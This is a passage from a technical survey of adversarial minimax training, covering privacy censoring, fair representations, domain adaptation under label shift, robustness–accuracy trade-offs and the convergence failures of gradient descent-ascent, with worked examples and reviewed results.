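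Censoring also protects people only on average. Suppose an encoder reveals s with certainty for 1 per cent of people and reveals nothing about the rest. If s is evenly split, the mutual information is only 0.007 nats and the best attacker is right 50.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are close to those for perfect censoring, even though the people in that 1 per cent have no privacy.

A stricter form, local differential privacy, rules this out. Each person adds noise before releasing anything, and the inequality must hold for any two inputs a person might have. This limits inference about every attribute, but the noise can ruin the data. Hamm added such noise to data that had been compressed to 20 dimensions but not censored. Without noise, attackers were right about 80, 50 and 30 per cent of the time on faces, speech and motion respectively. Stopping them required a κ of about 10 or less,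 which destroyed accuracy on the intended tasks. Even κ = 10 is a weak guarantee, since it allows an output to be 22,000 times as likely for one input as for another.

With minimax filters, the attacks stayed close to guessing at every noise level, including zero. But a filter without noise cannot satisfy differential privacy, so Hamm combined filtering with added noise. Filtering first can shrink the range of the data, so less noise is needed for the same κ. This order gave better task accuracy on faces and motion. Adding noise first is safer if users do not trust whoever trains the filter, because no later processing can weaken the guarantee.

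### A variational method for releasing data

Recent systems keep the same game but change the encoder or how it is checked. *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release* (Alsulaimawi and Liu, 2026) starts from the mutual information derived above. The method is variational, meaning that a trained network q(s|z) replaces the unknown p(s|z). For each input, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution and samples z from it. A small penalty discourages distributions far from the standard normal. The adversary and task head usually take two steps for each encoder step.

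They measured results by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the table below, the first row uses pairs of MNIST digits, the second uses celebrity photographs, and the third uses phone motion data from 30 people.

| Task to keep | Attribute to hide | Task AUC | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Whether the sum is even | 0.978 | 0.531 |
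| Smiling | Sex | 0.924 | 0.547 |
| Activity | Person | 0.891 | 0.523 |

On the digits, an encoder trained with no privacy term had a task AUC of 0.987 and an attack AUC of 0.943. Adding noise to the representation without an adversary reduced the attack AUC only to 0.871. As the number of adversary steps per encoder step increased, the attack AUC fell from 0.891 with none to 0.623 with one, 0.531 with two and 0.508 with ten, while the task AUC fell only from 0.982 to 0.971.

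The digit test is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Alsulaimawi and Liu treat the sum and its parity as independent, but the sum determines its parity. Their system releases the sum labels along with z, which reveals the parity. The high task AUC is also misleading. A representation that revealed only which pair the sum belonged to (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on) would hide parity almost completely and still have an average AUC of about 0.97 over the 19 possible sums. The other two tests avoid this problem, although the attackers in all three were fresh networks of the same size as the adversary, and a larger one might recover more of the sensitive attribute. Alsulaimawi and Liu did not compare their method with earlier adversarial ones.

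Their distributed version is for hospitals or phones that cannot pool their data. Each client keeps its own encoder, adversary and sensitive labels, and sends only z and the task labels to a server. The server trains a shared task head and sends it back, and each client uses it to update its encoder. If the clients' data are independent and the server follows the protocol, the server learns at most

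I(z; s) + I(y; s | z)

about a client's sensitive attribute. The second term is what the task labels themselves reveal, and no encoder can remove it.

With five clients on the motion data, the task AUC was 0.887 and the attack AUC 0.518, almost the same as for a single central system. But the data were divided by person, so a server that can identify which client sent z can narrow the 30 people down to about six. For the photographs, Alsulaimawi and Liu calculate that a client would send about 16,000 numbers per round instead of its encoder's roughly 500,000 parameters, but they did not measure actual traffic.

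### Fairness with a stated confidence

A representation can look fair on the data used to build it and fail on new data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user set a maximum disparity and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. Their program

1. sets aside 10 per cent of the training data;
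2. trains an encoder on the rest, using an adversary to keep the estimated disparity below the maximum;
3. freezes the encoder and trains a separate adversary to predict s from z;
4. runs this adversary on the data set aside and computes a confidence interval for the disparity of its guesses;
5. returns the encoder if the whole interval lies within the maximum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

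If the adversary guesses "woman" for 34 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, the estimated disparity is 0.04. If the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.07, the encoder passes when the maximum allowed disparity is 0.08 but fails when it is 0.05. If it fails, the program does not try another encoder on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

Luo and colleagues compared this with six other methods on Adult, health insurance records and Californian census data, training each method 20 times on different samples. They allowed a 10 per cent chance of failure. Their method stayed within the maximum in at least 90 per cent of runs and found a solution in at least 90 per cent. Several others, including that of Madras and colleagues, stayed within the maximum on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. They failed more often when the maximum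 was small or when the new classifier was trained to predict s itself. One older method with certificates also stayed within the maximum, but the disparities it certified were often several times larger.

Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10 per cent, because a method with a true failure rate of 25 per cent would still fail at most twice in 20 runs about 9 per cent of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary in step 3 is the best possible one, but the program trains an ordinary network, which may not be as good. The confidence interval accounts for the limited sample of people but not for a weak adversary. Luo and colleagues considered using theoretical upper limits on the disparity, which would not need a perfect adversary, but found them too loose to leave a useful representation.

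## Costs that perfect optimisation would not remove

Better optimisation can fix problems caused by a weak inner player or a badly chosen step size, but not those imposed by the objective itself, which would remain even at the exact minimax point. Sometimes two goals conflict, so no encoder or classifier can fully meet both. In other cases a good solution exists, but the objective gives a useless one the same value, so optimising it does not favour the good one.

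### Hiding a group when label rates differ

Suppose an encoder hides a yes-or-no attribute so well that z has the same distribution in both groups. Any task head then gives the positive label to the same share of each group. Call this share q, and let r₀ and r₁ be the shares that truly have the positive label. Within a group, q minus the true share equals the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives, so its size cannot exceed the group's total error rate:

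|q − r₀| ≤ err₀ and |q − r₁| ≤ err₁

Adding the two gives

err₀ + err₁ ≥ |q − r₀| + |q − r₁| ≥ |r₀ − r₁|

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that this limit holds for fair representations, whatever the encoder, training method or amount of data.

If 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other have the positive label, and a classifier predicts positive for the same share q of each group, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 30 per cent. When q is 45 per cent, each group has an error rate of at least 15 per cent. When q is 30 per cent, the first group may have no errors, but the classifier gets at least half of the second group's positives wrong, so that group's error rate is at least 30 per cent.

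An outer player that minimises average error will choose between these according to group size. If the second group is a tenth of the population, q = 0.3 allows an overall error of 3 per cent, while q = 0.6 gives at least 27 per cent. Minimising the average error therefore puts all the errors on the smaller group.

The limit is weaker when the features hide the group only partly. If V is the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions, the groups' errors sum to at least |r₀ − r₁| − V. With V = 0.1, the limit in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.2. V is also the best possible score of the group-balanced adversary that Madras and colleagues used.

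Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult census data, where 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women have the higher income. Under complete parity, a classifier's error rates for men and women must sum to at least the difference between these proportions, 0.197.

| Weight on the adversary, λ | Men's error rate plus women's | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.275 | 0.189 |
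| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Errors rose as the gap fell, as the theorem would suggest, but the theorem explains little of the total. Income is hard to predict from these records, and the two sexes' error rates already summed to more than 0.197 without an adversary. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added only 0.02 to that sum. Raising the weight to 50 added another 0.065 but hardly changed the gap, so parity did not require that last increase. The figures imply that, between no adversary and a weight of 50, men's error rate rose from 19.5 to 23.6 per cent and women's from 8.0 to 12.4 per cent.

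Some other definitions of fairness avoid the limit. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier has equal error rates in the two groups, even when their label rates differ. A perfect classifier also satisfies equalised odds, but it would approve 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, so these definitions suit only a lender who accepts unequal approval rates.

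### Label shift in domain adaptation

The two groups in the proof can also be the source and target domains. If the features match exactly and the source error is zero, the target error is at least the difference in label rates. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a source with equal numbers of cats and dogs and a target with 75 per cent cats. With matched features, a classifier that is perfect on the source must label half of the target images as dogs, so its target accuracy is at most 75 per cent.

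Label shift is a change in label rates, and strictly the term applies only when the inputs within each class stay the same. If the features match across domains and the source error is zero, accuracy on a target with only one label cannot exceed that label's share of the source. The Waterbirds test of Kim and colleagues has such a target. In their similar test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, DANN reduced accuracy from 35.5 to 23.5 per cent, although the sex of the people pictured may also have caused errors.

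Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, had earlier proved a limit in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which an ideal discriminator measures:

err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (√JSD(labels) − √JSD(features))²

The bound applies when the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. If the features match and the label rates are 0.3 and 0.6, the bound is only 0.033 with the divergence measured in bits, while the simpler argument gives 0.3.

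They also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digits with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Label shift would produce this pattern, but so could an encoder that matched the wrong digits to one another.

### Matched domains with every target label wrong

Equal label rates do not make matching safe. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which each input is a single number:

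- source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2;
- target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2.

A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is correct on every input in both domains. If the encoder adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input, both domains are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But the source label is 1 when the encoded value z is above 1/2, and the target label is 1 when z is below 1/2. At any z, the task head's output is therefore correct in one domain and wrong in the other. The two error rates always sum to 1, so a task head with zero source error has 100 per cent target error.

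An encoder that maps each target input x to 2 − x instead would also spread the target evenly from 0 to 1, but the target labels would then agree with the source labels. Both encoders have zero source error and reduce the discriminator to chance accuracy, so they have the same adversarial objective value. Both are therefore minimax solutions, and the training data provide no way to tell the perfect encoder from the useless one.

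Half of the inputs in each domain have label 1, so the limit from differences in label rates is zero here. The encoder has changed how features relate to labels, which raises the last term of the Ben-David bound from 0 to 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion.

### Conditional matching, reweighting and relaxed alignment

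Matching features within each class, rather than overall, removes both problems. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that if z has the same distribution in both domains for every true label, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the source error rate of the worst class. This holds because each class then has the same error rate in both domains. If the worst class has an error rate of 5 per cent on the source, neither domain's overall error can exceed 5 per cent, however much the label rates change.

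Conditional matching is difficult because it requires the target labels. CDAN gives its discriminator the task head's predictions, but this does not solve the problem. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the Jensen–Shannon limit to CDAN and to any number of classes.

They therefore match the target to a reweighted source, in which each class has the weight

w(y) = (share of y in the target) / (share of y in the source)

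If the positive share is 0.3 in the source and 0.6 in the target, positive source examples get a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 0.57. The discriminator then compares two datasets with the same label proportions, so matching them no longer forces errors.

A program can estimate the target share from the classifier's mistakes on the source. Suppose the classifier gives the positive label to 90 per cent of true positives and 10 per cent of true negatives, and to 58 per cent of target inputs. The target's positive share t then satisfies

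0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.58

so t = 0.6. This assumes that the 90 and 10 per cent rates also hold in the target, which is true if the features match within each class. The method thus relies on the property it is trying to produce, and the theory does not guarantee that the estimated weights approach the true ones during training.

To test this, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30 per cent of the source images in half the classes. The table gives average target accuracy, in per cent, on VisDA (synthetic to real images) and Office-Home.

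| Method | VisDA | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| DANN | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| DANN with estimated weights | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| DANN with true weights | 62.1 | 60.9 |

An experiment on digits shows more precisely where the fault lies. Using the true weights only in the discriminator's loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2 to 94.4 per cent, while using them only in the task loss raised it to just 84.5. Plain DANN also got worse after a few passes through the data, and the reweighted version did not. These results are better evidence for the label-shift explanation than the falling curves alone.

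Reweighting looked weaker in a larger comparison. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods on 560 pairs of source and target datasets of images, text and tables. When label proportions changed severely, nearly every method, including those without a discriminator, did worse than training on the source alone. The reweighted versions of DANN and CDAN improved on the originals but often still did worse than source-only training. One possible reason for the difference is how each study chose when to stop training. Garg and colleagues used source accuracy, whereas Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported the best target accuracy reached at any point in training, and a user without target labels could not identify that point.

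A correction that Garg and colleagues could add to almost any method worked better. It samples equally from each class during training, using predicted labels for the target data. After training, it estimates the target's label proportions and rescales the classifier's probabilities to match. This often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy under large label shifts and changed accuracy by less than half a point when there was no shift. No method was best everywhere. On text, a classifier trained only on source data, with its probabilities rescaled in this way, did best.

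Average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on particular classes. In *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that CDAN averaged 68.0 per cent on Office-Home but only 20.3 per cent on the five worst classes of each transfer. They gave more weight to classes that the network rarely predicted, and added a penalty that pushed target predictions towards those classes. Accuracy on the worst five rose to 26.8 per cent, while the average was almost unchanged at 67.9 per cent.

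The approach of Wu and colleagues avoids estimating label proportions. It requires only that target features lie where source features are common enough:

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ c for every z

Features can be at most c times as common in the target as in the source, so c = 1 forces exact matching. If the share of positives is 0.3 in the source and 0.6 in the target, c = 2 allows a perfect classifier because positives can then be twice as common in the target. But a larger c also allows more error on the target. If the classifier is wrong on 3 per cent of the source, the features where it fails may be up to c times as common in the target, so c = 2 allows 6 per cent error there even if labels agree across the two domains.

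Relaxed alignment does not rule out the counterexample, because its features match exactly and so satisfy the condition for any c of at least 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such alignments remain possible. Their guarantees add assumptions about the data and the encoder, for example that the encoder does not map similar inputs to distant features.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

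In robust learning, the conflict depends on the data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a distribution in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

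With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that maximises clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.1 per cent of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack.

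No clever combination of features escapes this. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. Without an attack, it comes from an example labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong, which happens 5 per cent of the time. Under attack, it can come from an example labelled +1 whose strong feature is right, which happens 95 per cent of the time. The classifier must give both the same answer. Applying this argument to all inputs gives

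robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

Here p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy.

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) argues that the example misleadingly suggests weak features alone can give the best clean accuracy. It gives a variant where the best classifier needs both kinds of feature, but clean accuracy still conflicts with robustness. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves a related result for two normally distributed classes. Under its assumptions, the classifier with the lowest possible clean error misclassifies at least half of the inputs under attack.

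Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues gave a different reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). Suppose that any two images with different labels differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. Changing each pixel of an image by at most ε then leaves it closer to its original than to any image with another label. A rule that gives each input the label of the nearest original image is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in several standard image datasets and found that the classes were more than 2ε apart.

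Both arguments are correct, but they assume different data. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap once the attacker can move the weak features, whereas Yang and colleagues assume a gap that the attacker cannot cross. Yang and colleagues also show only that a suitable classifier exists. The nearest-image rule needs every original image in advance, but a network has to learn from a limited sample. A gap between the photographs in a dataset also does not rule out small changes that alter what a picture shows, such as those Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

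### The accuracy cost in 186 networks

In a July 2026 study, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards with published results for undefended networks. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an undefended network with the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
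|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In the second row, the budget limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Bunzel found a match for 184 networks, but 94 of the matches were only approximate, which explains the large difference on CIFAR-100. Only two robust networks beat their undefended match, each by 0.4 points. Compared with the best undefended network of any architecture, the average losses ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points.

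These figures show the loss in current robust networks, which may be larger than the unavoidable loss. The undefended results come from separate papers with different training methods, and some of the robust networks used extra data. The gap has also narrowed on ImageNet, where robust networks published in 2019 averaged 25 points below the best undefended network of the time, and those from 2024 averaged 14 points below. Better architectures and training removed part of the early gap, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the rest is unavoidable.

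### How λ and ε set the trade-off

In all three games, the inner player penalises information that could help with the task. The label rate of a group or domain helps to predict the labels of its members, and weak features help to predict the labels of unaltered images. These particular conflicts disappear if the label rates are equal across groups or domains, or if the weak features add nothing to the strong ones.

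The games differ in whether the lost accuracy serves a purpose. A lender who demands equal approval rates has chosen to give up some accuracy for parity, and can measure how much because both groups have labels. In domain adaptation, matching is only a means to target accuracy, so the errors it causes bring no benefit, and they cannot be detected without target labels. A robust classifier gives up accuracy on clean inputs for protection that its user wants, but researchers still dispute whether this trade-off is unavoidable for images.

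λ sets a price on leaked information. Take the groups with label rates of 0.3 and 0.6, and suppose the encoder can reach the theoretical limit, where the errors sum to 0.3 − P if the gap in positive predictions is P. With the group-balanced adversary, and errors in place of log loss, the outer player minimises

(0.3 − P) + λP

For λ below 1, the best choice is P = 0.3, which gives perfect predictions and no parity. For λ above 1, the best choice is P = 0, which gives full parity and errors that sum to 0.3. No λ makes a compromise strictly better than both extremes. Real losses are curved, so λ has a more gradual effect, as it did on the Adult data, but doubling λ will not necessarily halve the leak.

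ε instead limits what the attacker may do. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the averaging classifier's accuracy under attack depends on the budget as follows, while the strong feature alone always gives 95 per cent.

| ε | Averaging classifier, accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 |
| 0.01 | 97.7 |
| 0.02 | 84.1 |
| 0.03 | 50.0 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 |

An outer player that maximises robust accuracy over these two classifiers switches to the strong feature when ε passes about 0.014, and clean accuracy drops from 99.9 to 95 per cent. If real attackers can change features by at most 0.01, training with ε = 0.02 lowers accuracy both on clean inputs and under the attacks that occur.

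## Why gradient training circles, stalls or diverges

Gradient descent-ascent may never reach a minimax point, even in a game with a single obvious solution. Take f(u, v) = uv, where u and v may have any value and the only saddle point is (0, 0). The gradient in u is v and the gradient in v is u, so simultaneous steps of size η give

u′ = u − ηv

v′ = v + ηu

Squaring both lines and adding them gives

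u′² + v′² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²)

Every step therefore takes the pair further from the solution. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent a step, so the distance itself grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it. The distance grows because each step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the current point. The step follows a tangent to the circle centred on the solution and passing through the current point, so it ends outside that circle.

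Alternating steps do better but still don't converge. If the inner player uses the updated u, the quantity u² + v² − ηuv stays constant, so (u, v) stays on an ellipse around the solution. With η = 0.1, the furthest point of the ellipse is about 5 per cent further from the solution than the nearest.

### The rotating part of the Jacobian

The game's Jacobian shows how each player's step direction changes when either player moves. If u and v are single numbers, it is

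| | Change with u | Change with v |
|---|---|---|
| Outer player | f_uu | f_uv |
| Inner player | −f_uv | −f_vv |

Here f_uu and f_vv are the curvatures of f in u and in v, and f_uv is the rate at which the slope in u changes with v. The two off-diagonal entries are equal in ordinary training, where all the parameters reduce one loss, but have opposite signs in a zero-sum game, because one player minimises f while the other maximises it. These opposite signs make (u, v) rotate around the solution, and only the curvatures can pull it inwards.

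The eigenvalues of the Jacobian combine the two effects. A pair of eigenvalues a ± ib means that the players turn around the solution at rate b and approach it at rate a, or move away from it if a is negative. One simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance, on average, by (1 − ηa)² + η²b². This is less than 1 only if

η < 2a / (a² + b²)

| f(u, v) | a | b | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
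| uv | 0 | 1 | No step size works |
| 0.5u² + uv − 0.5v² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5u² + 10uv − 0.5v² | 1 | 10 | 0.02 |

The last two functions have the same curvatures, but making the coupling ten times as strong cuts the largest safe step by a factor of 50. Ordinary training has b = 0, so its largest safe step is 2/a, which depends only on curvature.

### A best response that jumps

A different failure occurs when the best response changes abruptly. Let

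f(u, v) = v² − u² + 2uv

with both numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Since f curves upward in v, the inner player's best response is always at an end of its range: 0.5 if u is positive and −0.5 if u is negative. The value function is

φ(u) = 0.25 + |u| − u²

Its minimum is 0.25, at u = 0, where both ends are best responses.

Suppose training starts at (0, 0.5), a minimax point, and uses steps of 0.1. The gradient in u is 1, so u moves to −0.1, then to −0.22, −0.364 and finally −0.5, the edge of its range. The inner player should jump to v = −0.5 as soon as u becomes negative, but the slope at v = 0.5 still points upward, so v stays at 0.5. The objective at the final point, (−0.5, 0.5), is −0.5, which appears very good for the outer player. But the true worst case for u = −0.5 is 0.5, the highest value φ takes anywhere.

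At that point the inner player gives its worst possible reply, but its slope there is zero, so training stalls. A small downward disturbance to v would only move the pair to the next corner, (−0.5, −0.5), where the slope in u is zero and training stalls again. If small disturbances kept hitting both numbers, the pair would keep moving from corner to corner, and u would pass through 0 without stopping.

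Hamm and Noh tested six surfaces on this square, including one whose best response jumps in the same way. Alternating gradient steps, run from 100 random starting points, failed on all three surfaces that have no saddle point. In the example above, if the outer player instead waits for an exact best response before each step, u oscillates within 0.1 of zero, and smaller steps bring it closer.

Hamm and Noh also trained a domain adaptation network ten times to transfer digit recognition from MNIST to MNIST-M. With a single discriminator, some runs never converged and did badly even on the source digits. Successful runs reached an error rate of about 27 per cent on the target digits. Hamm and Noh accept that minimax training can be unstable for several reasons, so a jumping best response may not have caused the failures.

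### Several equally good attacks

In robust training, even an exact best response can send the outer player the wrong way. Imagine a classifier with two parameters, u₁ and u₂, and an image with two possible attacks. The losses under the two attacks are

ℓ₁ = 2u₁ + u₂

ℓ₂ = −2u₁ + u₂

The value function is the larger of the two losses, 2|u₁| + u₂. (Real losses are not negative, but adding the same constant to both would not affect the argument.) At u₁ = u₂ = 0, both losses are 0. If training uses the first attack, whose loss has gradient (2, 1), a step of size 0.1 moves the parameters to (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under the first attack falls to −0.5, but the loss under the second rises to 0.3, which is the new worst case. A step of the same size against the second attack, starting from the same point, also raises the worst-case loss to 0.3.

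This is not a minimum, because the average of the two gradients, (0, 1), lowers both losses. The counterexample of Latorre and colleagues relies on this kind of tie, and their method looks for such a combination of gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes the practical problem that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others.

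Exact ties may be rare, but a near-tie can also make a step of ordinary size raise the worst case. At u₁ = 0.01, the first attack is the only best response, yet a step of 0.1 raises the worst case from 0.02 to 0.28. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that near-ties are common between attacks found from different starting points.

The next step can undo this damage. After the first step in the example, the second attack causes a clearly higher loss, so the next search finds it. A step against it brings the parameters to (0, −0.2) and the worst-case loss to −0.2, the same result as two steps along the average gradient. This may partly explain why ordinary PGD training works as well as it does, although the losses of real networks are not linear.

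### Domain-adversarial training as a three-player game

Earlier sections treated the encoder and task head as one outer player. Acuna and colleagues treat them as two, which gives a game with three networks, each minimising its own cost:

| Player | Cost |
|---|---|
| Task head | T + d |
| Encoder | T + λd |
| Discriminator | −d |

T is the task loss on the source, and d is the discriminator's current estimate of the divergence between the domains. In DANN, d is the negative of the discriminator's loss and doesn't depend on the task head, so the task head minimises only T. In margin disparity and similar methods, d compares the discriminator's predictions with the task head's, so it affects all three players.

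To show that the two readings can disagree, Acuna and colleagues use a game with one number per player:

J = ½(h² + 4he + e² − v²)

The task head chooses h and the encoder chooses e, both to minimise J, while the discriminator chooses v to maximise it. At (0, 0, 0) no player can gain by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the three-player game. But if the task head and encoder move together, to h = −1 and e = 1, J falls from 0 to −1. Moving further in the same direction lowers J without limit, so the two-player game, in which the task head and encoder act as one player, has no equilibrium.

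Both readings give the same gradients, so the choice between them changes only what counts as a solution, not the training. In this example, gradient steps would not settle at the three-player equilibrium anyway, because h and e move further apart if they start slightly apart. The convergence analysis covers only equilibria where the symmetric part of the Jacobian, the part without rotation, pulls inwards in every direction. For DANN, a small joint move by the encoder and task head cannot help at such an equilibrium either, so the two readings agree there.

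The more practical result is a limit on the learning rate. Near one of these equilibria, infinitely small steps always converge. Finite steps behave like a slightly different motion, with an extra term proportional to η. In ordinary training this term is harmless or even useful, but in a game it pushes the players outwards if they turn faster than they approach. For every pair of eigenvalues a ± ib with b greater than a, training is stable only if

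η < 2a / (b² − a²)

When b is much larger than a, this is almost the same as the limit derived above for exact steps.

Acuna and colleagues illustrate it with T = h² + 2he + e², d = e² + 99ev − v² and λ = 1. The eigenvalues are 2 and about 3 ± 99i, so training converges only if the learning rate is below about 0.0006. The paper gives 0.0062, but at that rate the distance from the solution would grow by about 16 per cent a step. Without the term 99ev, which couples the encoder to the discriminator, training would converge at rates up to 0.38.

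In experiments with DANN on two sets of handwritten digits, plain gradient descent was more stable at large step sizes than gradient descent with momentum. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. These results fit the theory only loosely. The analysis assumes exact gradients and a starting point near an equilibrium, and the second assumption is hard to check for a real network.

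### Local minimax points

Gradient methods use only the local slope, so at best they can be expected to find a solution that holds among nearby choices. Researchers usually took this to be a local saddle point, where neither player gains by a small move of its own. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target when one player moves first, and that some simple functions have no such point. For f(u, v) = sin(u + v), the outer player changes u to lower the sine and the inner player changes v to raise it. No value of u + v is both a minimum and a maximum, so at least one player can always gain by a small move.

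They propose the local minimax point instead. A pair (u*, v*) qualifies if, for every small enough distance r, any u within r of u* and any v within r of v* satisfy

f(u*, v) ≤ f(u*, v*) ≤ max over w within h(r) of v* of f(u, w)

The function h(r) limits how far the inner player may move in reply, and must shrink to zero as r does. The first inequality makes v* a best response among nearby choices. The second means that no small move by the outer player helps once the inner player has made a nearby reply. For a local saddle point, the right-hand side of the second inequality would be f(u, v*), because the inner player would not reply.

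In the sine game, every pair with u + v = π/2 is a local minimax point, because the inner player can adjust v to restore the sum. The origin is also a local minimax point of −0.5u² + 2uv − v², which has no saddle point. But the minimax points of v² − u² + 2uv on the square are not local minimax points. If u moves slightly below 0 from (0, 0.5), the reply that makes the move unprofitable is at v = −0.5, a full unit away. A true solution can therefore lie outside the set of points that gradient methods can be expected to find.

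Jin and colleagues proved that, if the inner player is much faster than the outer player, the points to which gradient descent-ascent returns after a small disturbance are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. Training may still go round a closed loop instead of settling at one of these points.

### Two-speed training

The function −u² + 5uv − v², which Jin and colleagues use, illustrates the effect of a faster inner player. The table gives the average change in distance from the function's minimax point, (0, 0), per simultaneous step, with the outer player's step size fixed at 0.01.

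| Inner player's step size | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Grows by 0.1% |
| 0.02 | Shrinks by 0.8% |
| 0.1 | Shrinks by 8.3% |
| 1.2 | Grows by 27% |

A fast inner player keeps v close to its best response, 2.5u. The outer gradient is then close to 10.5u, the slope of the value function 5.25u², so each outer step moves u in the right direction. At equal speeds, v lags too far behind its best response, and with an inner step size of 1.2, v overshoots it by more at each step. When f = uv, no ratio of speeds works, because f is linear in v and the inner player has no best response unless u is 0.

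In 2020, Tianyi Lin, Chi Jin and Michael Jordan analysed two-speed training as approximate gradient descent on the value function, with an error that stays small because v keeps up. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, worked out how much faster the inner player must be. Ha assumes that gradients change at a rate of at most L, and that the inner player's slope cannot vanish before its error does:

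½ ‖∇ᵥf‖² ≥ m (φ(u) − f(u, v))

The ratio C = L/m measures how hard the inner problem is. To guarantee convergence from any starting point, the inner step must be larger than the outer step by a factor of order C². For C = 10, this factor is roughly in the hundreds, depending on a constant. Near a solution, a factor of order C is enough if f is also strongly concave in v.

To prove that smaller factors can fail, Ha constructed a game in which training circles forever, even with exact gradients. The value function is a simple bowl, half the squared length of u. But the inner player stays a quarter turn behind its best response, so the outer gradient points along the circle instead of towards the centre. Much larger factors don't help either, because they slow the outer player and let noise in the inner gradients push it off course. Even at the best factor, the number of steps needed with noisy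 gradients grows as C⁴ with L fixed, so doubling C can require up to 16 times as many steps. More elaborate methods have better guarantees.

These results can't be used to choose step sizes for a real discriminator, because C is unknown and the inequality may not hold. They do support giving the inner player more or larger steps. DANN uses the same learning rate for all its networks, but its schedule for λ partly has the effect of slowing the encoder, since the encoder hardly responds to the discriminator early in training. In Alsulaimawi and Liu's censoring experiments, a newly trained attacker recovered less information when the adversary had taken more steps per encoder step.

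### Which faults affect which games

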